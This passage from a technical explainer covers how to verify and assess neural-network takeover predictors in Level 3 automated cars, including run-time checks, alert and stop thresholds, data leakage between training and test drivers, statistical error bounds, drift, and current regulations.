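When a flag appears, the car can allow more time for the takeover, collect more information or continue driving itself, because an alert is not always the best response.

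**Earlier takeover requests.** Eriksson's *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* cites research showing that drivers react more slowly after exposure to automation. The car can compensate by requesting a takeover sooner. If DeepTake predicts a takeover within 2.6 seconds but the prediction fails its check, the controller could allow more than 6.1 seconds, as if the network had predicted the slowest class. The driver loses only a few seconds of automated driving. This only works when the need for a takeover is known in advance, for example at a motorway exit. The car can't request a takeover earlier for an obstacle that its sensors have only just detected.

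**A second sensor.** Suppose a flagged "attentive" prediction has a 4% chance of being wrong, and a separate camera system recognises 90% of inattentive drivers and wrongly flags 10% of attentive ones. If the camera also indicates attention, the odds of inattention become

(0.04 / 0.96) × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.0046,

a probability of about 0.5%, and the controller can stay silent. If the camera indicates inattention, the probability rises to 27%, and an alert is justified. Only about 13% of the flagged predictions would then lead to an alert, instead of all of them.

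The calculation assumes that the two systems make independent errors for a given driver state. Two cameras would both be less accurate when the driver wears sunglasses, and a camera and an eye tracker might both fail to detect that a driver looking at the road is thinking about something else. A grip sensor on the steering wheel would fail for different reasons, but it is less useful at Level 3, where the driver may be allowed to let go.

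With delayed switching, the car asks the driver to take over but keeps steering until there is better evidence that the driver is ready, such as two passed checks and a hand on the wheel. Slowing down lets it wait longer. A car 200 metres away reaches the end of its permitted road section in 12 seconds at 60 km/h and 18 seconds at 40 km/h. With a check every four seconds, the lower speed allows four complete checks instead of three.

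Delaying the handover is safe only while the automation can still handle the situation. If a failing sensor triggered the takeover request, waiting may be worse than handing over to a driver who is half ready. The car must also make clear who is in control, because a driver who starts steering may wrongly assume the handover has already happened.

**A minimum-risk stop** does not require a response from the driver, but other drivers may run into the stopped car. The cost formula therefore gives a much higher threshold than for an alert. If a needless stop is half as harmful as failing to stop for an unresponsive driver, the car should stop only when the probability that the driver is unresponsive exceeds 1/3. A flagged prediction with a 4% error rate is far below that threshold, and the 27% after a warning from the second sensor is also too low.

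The driver's response to an alert provides much stronger evidence. Suppose an attentive driver fails to acknowledge an alert 10% of the time and an inattentive one 60% of the time. One ignored alert then raises the probability that the driver is inattentive from 27% to 69%. The United Nations regulation allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable, which is enough for seven checks at four-second intervals. In that time, the car can escalate from a light to a buzzer to a vibrating seat while slowing down, before it stops in a live lane.

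## Judging whether the evidence is good enough

Before a car with such a system goes on sale, an assessor from outside the design team has to decide whether the manufacturer's claims about it are believable. It makes sense to test five claims in this order, because a failure early in the list can make the later evidence irrelevant:

1. The verified property rules out a real hazard.
2. The car runs the same model that the engineers verified.
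3. The verified regions cover drivers who are new to the network.
4. The error rates for each prediction and check result are close to those on the road.
5. The complete car keeps risk and nuisance within their limits.

### From the hazard to the property

The main hazard at Level 3 is a driver who can't retake control in the time available, and DeepTake's takeover-time classes don't quite measure this. Pakdamanian and colleagues set the class limits at 2.6 and 6.1 seconds, using percentiles from earlier driving studies. In their simulator, the alarm sounded about 140 metres before the obstacle, which gives the driver 13 seconds at 24 mph but less than seven at 47 mph, the top of the permitted range. A driver who needs eight seconds would therefore retake control in time at 24 mph but not at 47 mph, yet DeepTake puts both takeovers in the same class. An assessor should check how much time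 the driver has in each situation and whether the classes separate drivers who can meet that limit from those who can't.

DeepTake's takeover time also ends when the driver presses two buttons on the steering wheel. A driver could press them promptly and still steer badly.

A similar mismatch can go unnoticed when class names are ambiguous. Calinescu and colleagues describe their network as predicting the response to a takeover request, but call its classes attentive, semi-attentive and inattentive. If "inattentive" meant a slow takeover in the training data and a distracted driver in the risk model, the calculated risk would combine error rates for predicting slow takeovers with the consequences of distraction. The assessor needs to see the exact rule used to assign each recorded takeover to a class.

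### The verified model and the one in the car

A verifier that analyses only DeepTake's network starts from 21 rescaled numbers and does not check the steps that produce them. In those steps, Pakdamanian and colleagues remove outliers, smooth the signals, fill gaps with averages, pass the pulse signal through two filters and extract eye features with commercial software.

Suppose speed had an average of 60 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 in training, but the car's software divides by 12. A speed of 80 km/h then reaches the network as 1.67 instead of 2. This shift of 0.33 would move an input from the centre of a region with radius 0.25 to outside it. Smoothing can cause a different problem, because software that smooths a recording can use later readings that a moving car doesn't have yet. Pakdamanian and colleagues developed DeepTake offline, where this could happen.

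The car may also store the network's weights less precisely, for example as 8-bit integers. For weights between −1 and 1, the 256 possible values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. In a unit with 21 inputs, each as large as 3, the sum could shift by

21 × 3 × 0.004 ≈ 0.25.

This is a worst case, but it is far larger than the usual rounding differences between processors. The engineer can verify the 8-bit network directly, or prove that its margin never differs from the original network's by more than η within the region. With such a bound, the original proof also holds for the 8-bit network if the original margin always exceeds η there.

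An assessor can check much of this without repeating the proofs. They can compare digital fingerprints of the weight files to see whether the weights are the same, and replay raw sensor recordings through the car's software to see whether it produces the same 21 inputs and raw scores.

### Keeping each driver in one part of the data

Calinescu and colleagues split the driver data 60/15/25 but don't say whether all of a driver's data stayed in one part. For DeepTake, Pakdamanian and colleagues split the data randomly into 70%, 15% and 15%, and also used a tenfold cross-validation that kept each driver in one group. But they ran the cross-validation on the training data, so it doesn't show that the final 15% came from new drivers.

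If drivers were not kept apart, the test results suffer from leakage, meaning that the network has already learned something about the test cases during training. All 2,560 rows of data from a takeover event have the same label. The pulse sensor took 256 readings per second, but the eye tracker took only 60 and the simulator 20, so many successive rows must contain repeated or interpolated values. In a random split of single rows with 70% in training, the share of test rows with at least one immediate neighbour in the training data is

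1 − 0.3² = 91%.

That neighbour is 1/256 of a second away, so the network can classify the test row correctly by recognising the event.

Keeping each event together is better but not enough, because the gender and questionnaire inputs can help the network identify the driver. It might learn that a particular driver reacts slowly without learning to recognise other slow drivers.

Pakdamanian and colleagues also balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by blending similar real ones. If engineers apply SMOTE before splitting the data, some test examples may be blends of training examples. Applying it only to the training data, after the split, avoids this.

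*Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (Nakagama, Ishii and Yoshizoe, 2025) shows how misleading a badly chosen test can be. The researchers rebuilt three published detectors that infer drowsiness or distraction from steering and other vehicle data. One had a reported AUC of 0.97. (AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random drowsy case a higher score than a random alert one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The rebuilt detector also reached 0.97 on its own training data, but only 0.53 on separate test data, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 65%.

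Scoring a detector on its training data is a worse mistake than having the same drivers in the training and test data, so the drop for DeepTake could be much smaller. Nakagama and colleagues may also have had some leakage, because their three-second windows overlap by half and they don't state whether they tested on drivers who weren't in the training data. Their best detector, which reached 88% accuracy, could therefore be less accurate on new drivers.

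With 17 drivers, a 60/15/25 split by driver would leave about ten for training, three for calibration and four for testing, so all the error rates would depend on four people. Leaving out one driver at a time, as for coverage, makes better use of the data. But each round trains a different network, so the results evaluate the training method rather than the exact network that goes into the car. Testing that network requires new drivers. An assessor can at least use the published data and code to check how Calinescu and colleagues made the original split.

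### What a test without errors supports

The calculation that required 299 error-free takeovers for an error rate below 1% works for any number of independent cases. With no errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound p on the error rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 cases and no errors, the bound is 0.1%. One error raises it to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%, and two errors raise it to 6.3/n, or 0.21%.

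Only relevant cases count towards n. If the claim is about missing inattentive drivers, and drivers are inattentive in 5% of the 3,000 cases, n is 150 and the bound is 2%. Two run-time checks and three classes give 12 combinations of prediction and check results, each with its own claim. If each claim has a separate 95% bound, the probability that all 12 bounds hold could be as low as 40%. To be 95% confident that all 12 hold, the assessor should use about 5.5/n instead of 3/n.

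Successive readings from one driver are not independent, and they support much less than their number suggests. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cases per driver. The correlation ρ is 0 if one driver's cases are no more alike than those of different drivers, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. For 3,000 cases without errors, this gives roughly:

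| Drivers | Cases per driver | ρ | Effective cases | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | any | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 100 | 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 30 | 100 | 0.5 | 59 | 5% |

Longer recordings soon stop helping, because n_eff cannot exceed the number of drivers divided by ρ. For 17 drivers and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 170 effective cases, even with 2 million observations. With four test drivers, the limit is 40, so even if the network made no errors in testing, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

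The number of drivers also limits what an assessor can conclude about coverage. Suppose the engineer leaves out each of the 17 drivers in turn, and at least half of each one's readings fall inside verified regions. Up to 16% of all drivers could still have less than half of their readings inside those regions. An average over drivers would not reveal this, so the engineer should also report the lowest coverage for any single driver.

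### Who and what the test data leave out

Calinescu and colleagues use the shares measured on test data as the true probabilities in their controller model. They justify this with the law of large numbers, by which the shares approach the true probabilities as the test set grows. That only works if the test data are representative of what the car will encounter. If they are not, adding more data from the same kind of driver would make the estimates more precise without correcting their error.

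DeepTake's data lack older drivers and bad weather. Pakdamanian and colleagues also excluded three participants and dropped any data stream with more than half its values missing. This is reasonable for a first study, but a system used in real cars will have to handle drivers whose eye tracker works badly. Participants had 45 takeover events in about an hour and knew that they were responsible for the car's safety. A commuter who hasn't had a takeover request for weeks may respond quite differently.

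Labelling can also remove difficult cases. Nakagama and colleagues derived drowsiness values from brain activity and labelled the lowest 60% as awake and the highest 22.2% as drowsy. The 18% in between received neither label, although a detector in a car has to classify drivers in that range too.

An assessor can list the groups and conditions in the operational design domain, such as age, eyewear, lighting and length of the automated drive, and count the independent drivers tested in each. Reweighting can correct the proportions of groups in the data, but it can't provide error rates for a missing group, which the manufacturer should either test or exclude from the design domain. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* estimates error rates from readings taken with the system's own sensor. For driver monitoring, this means results from eye-tracking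 glasses don't automatically apply to a dashboard camera.

### Testing the complete car

Even if the error rates are accurate, the calculated risk of a trip depends on how drivers respond to alerts. The assessor should therefore ask for data from complete trips with new drivers and for a separate measure of their attention, such as expert review of the video.

Suppose 30 drivers make one trip each, the average risk is 90, and the standard deviation is 40. The 95% upper bound on the expected risk is

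90 + 1.70 × 40/√30 ≈ 102,

so the test doesn't show that the car meets a limit of 100. With the same average and spread, about 45 drivers would be enough.

### Drift, recalibration and updates

After the car goes on sale, its inputs may gradually change, for example because a camera ages or more owners wear glasses. A rising share of flagged inputs can reveal this kind of drift. If a check normally flags 40% of inputs, it should flag about 160 when given one input from each of 400 drivers. A count of 190 would be about three standard deviations above that and worth investigating.

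Drift can also change what the same readings mean. Owners who have come to trust the automation may respond more slowly, even though their readings and the number of flags stay the same. To detect this, the manufacturer has to compare predictions with what drivers do. It can do so at every takeover request because the car can time the response.

Collecting these data may be difficult in Europe. The EU's General Safety Regulation (2019/2144) requires drowsiness and distraction warning systems to delete their data immediately after processing and forbids giving third parties access. A takeover predictor that uses the same camera could face similar limits, so the manufacturer may need a test fleet driven by volunteers.

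If the network has become overconfident, the engineer can recalibrate it. *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022) found that uncalibrated driver-observation networks tend to be considerably overconfident. It tested temperature scaling and a second network that learns how to scale the confidence for each video. If either method only divides the raw scores by a positive number, proofs about the predicted class stay valid.

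| Change | Proofs about the class | What the engineer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | void | proofs, error rates and controller |
| Lower numerical precision | void unless the margin covers the difference | proofs or a bound on the difference, and error rates |
| New temperature or confidence threshold | still valid | any proofs about confidence, error rates and controller |
| New sensor or rescaling | valid for the rescaled numbers only | sensor-error limits, coverage, error rates and controller |
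| New mix of drivers or roads | still valid | coverage, error rates and controller |
| New alerts | still valid | driver-response probabilities and controller |

If software redesigned the controller automatically after each update, as in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, an approved car could run a controller that no assessor has seen. The assessor would have to approve the redesign procedure or examine each new controller before use. UN Regulation 156 on software updates already requires manufacturers to determine whether an update affects an approved system.

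### What current rules ask for

None of the following rules and standards makes formal verification compulsory:

| Document | Formal verification | Performance tests | Monitoring after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | not required | required | required |
| EU drowsiness and distraction rules | not required | required | not a specific requirement |
| Euro NCAP 2026 protocols | not required | needed for points | not part of the rating |
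| ISO 21448 | optional | expected | expected |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | optional | expected | expected |
| AMLAS | optional | usual, and can be combined with proof | expected for safety assumptions |

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping. An amendment adopted in 2022 raised its maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. A daydreaming driver can show both signs, so passing this test is no evidence that a predicted takeover time is right. Approval also involves track and road tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents.

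The EU has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024. Distraction warnings became compulsory for new models at the same time and for all new cars in July 2026. The drowsiness rules require tests with human participants. The distraction rules specify when the car must warn the driver, for example after the driver has looked down for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. A manufacturer can pass either test without proving anything about the neural network.

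Euro NCAP is a consumer rating, not a law, but its scores influence what manufacturers build. Its current protocols took effect in January 2026 and reward cars that detect distracted, drowsy and unresponsive drivers and adapt their assistance to the driver's state.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken, and a misclassified driver is a typical example. Manufacturers that follow it identify conditions that could trigger such errors, test known scenarios, search for unknown ones and keep monitoring after release. ISO/PAS 8800, which like ISO 21448 is not a law, was published in December 2024 and adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including requirements for datasets and a documented safety argument.

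AMLAS, a method from the University of York, comes closest to the approach in Safe-SCAD. It guides engineers through six stages, from defining the safety requirements to deployment, and helps them build an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. At the verification stage, the engineers can use tests, formal proofs or both. AMLAS also calls for verification data that the developers did not use to build the model.

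### Scenario tests or proofs

A manufacturer with a limited budget could reasonably choose scenario tests, in which many drivers go through chosen situations. These tests can reveal wrong labels, which a proof can't, and can cover the sensors, preprocessing, alerts and driver's response together. In the driver-alert design, the robustness check also added almost nothing to a simple confidence threshold. Simulator tests don't have to be expensive. Pakdamanian and colleagues paid each participant $20 for about an hour. At that rate, 100 more drivers would cost $2,000 in payments and provide 4,500 takeovers, although staff and equipment would cost far more.

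However, scenario tests also leave gaps. Three kinds of lighting, three age groups, four secondary tasks, and driving with or without glasses make 72 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1% in each would take 299 error-free takeovers per combination, or 21,528 in total, which is about 480 sessions like those for DeepTake, even if every takeover counted as independent. Tests can also miss errors between the chosen settings, as they did in the haze experiments by Paterson and colleagues.

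A proof also makes each test more informative. If the proof covers all likely sensor errors around a driver's recorded readings, the engineer doesn't have to repeat the test for each of those errors, although the proof doesn't extend the result to another driver.

Skipping the proofs would save little for a network as small as DeepTake, because they mostly need computer time. The shortage of drivers is a more serious gap, so additional money should go there first. For a camera network with millions of weights, proofs are much harder to obtain and may cover only tiny changes in the image, so scenario tests deserve most of the effort.

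### Acceptance table

| Claim | Accept if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The property matches a hazard | the classes separate drivers who can take over in the available time from those who can't | redefine the classes or the property |
| The verified model is in the car | weights and precision match, and replayed recordings give the same inputs and scores | repeat the proofs for the deployed version |
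| Coverage holds for new drivers | tests on entirely new drivers meet the target, including for the worst-covered groups | collect more data or restrict the design domain |
| Error rates are reliable | the upper bounds count independent drivers and are low enough for the controller | use the upper bounds in the design or test more drivers |
| The complete car meets its limits | the upper bounds on risk and nuisance from trips with new drivers are within the limits | allow supervised trials only |
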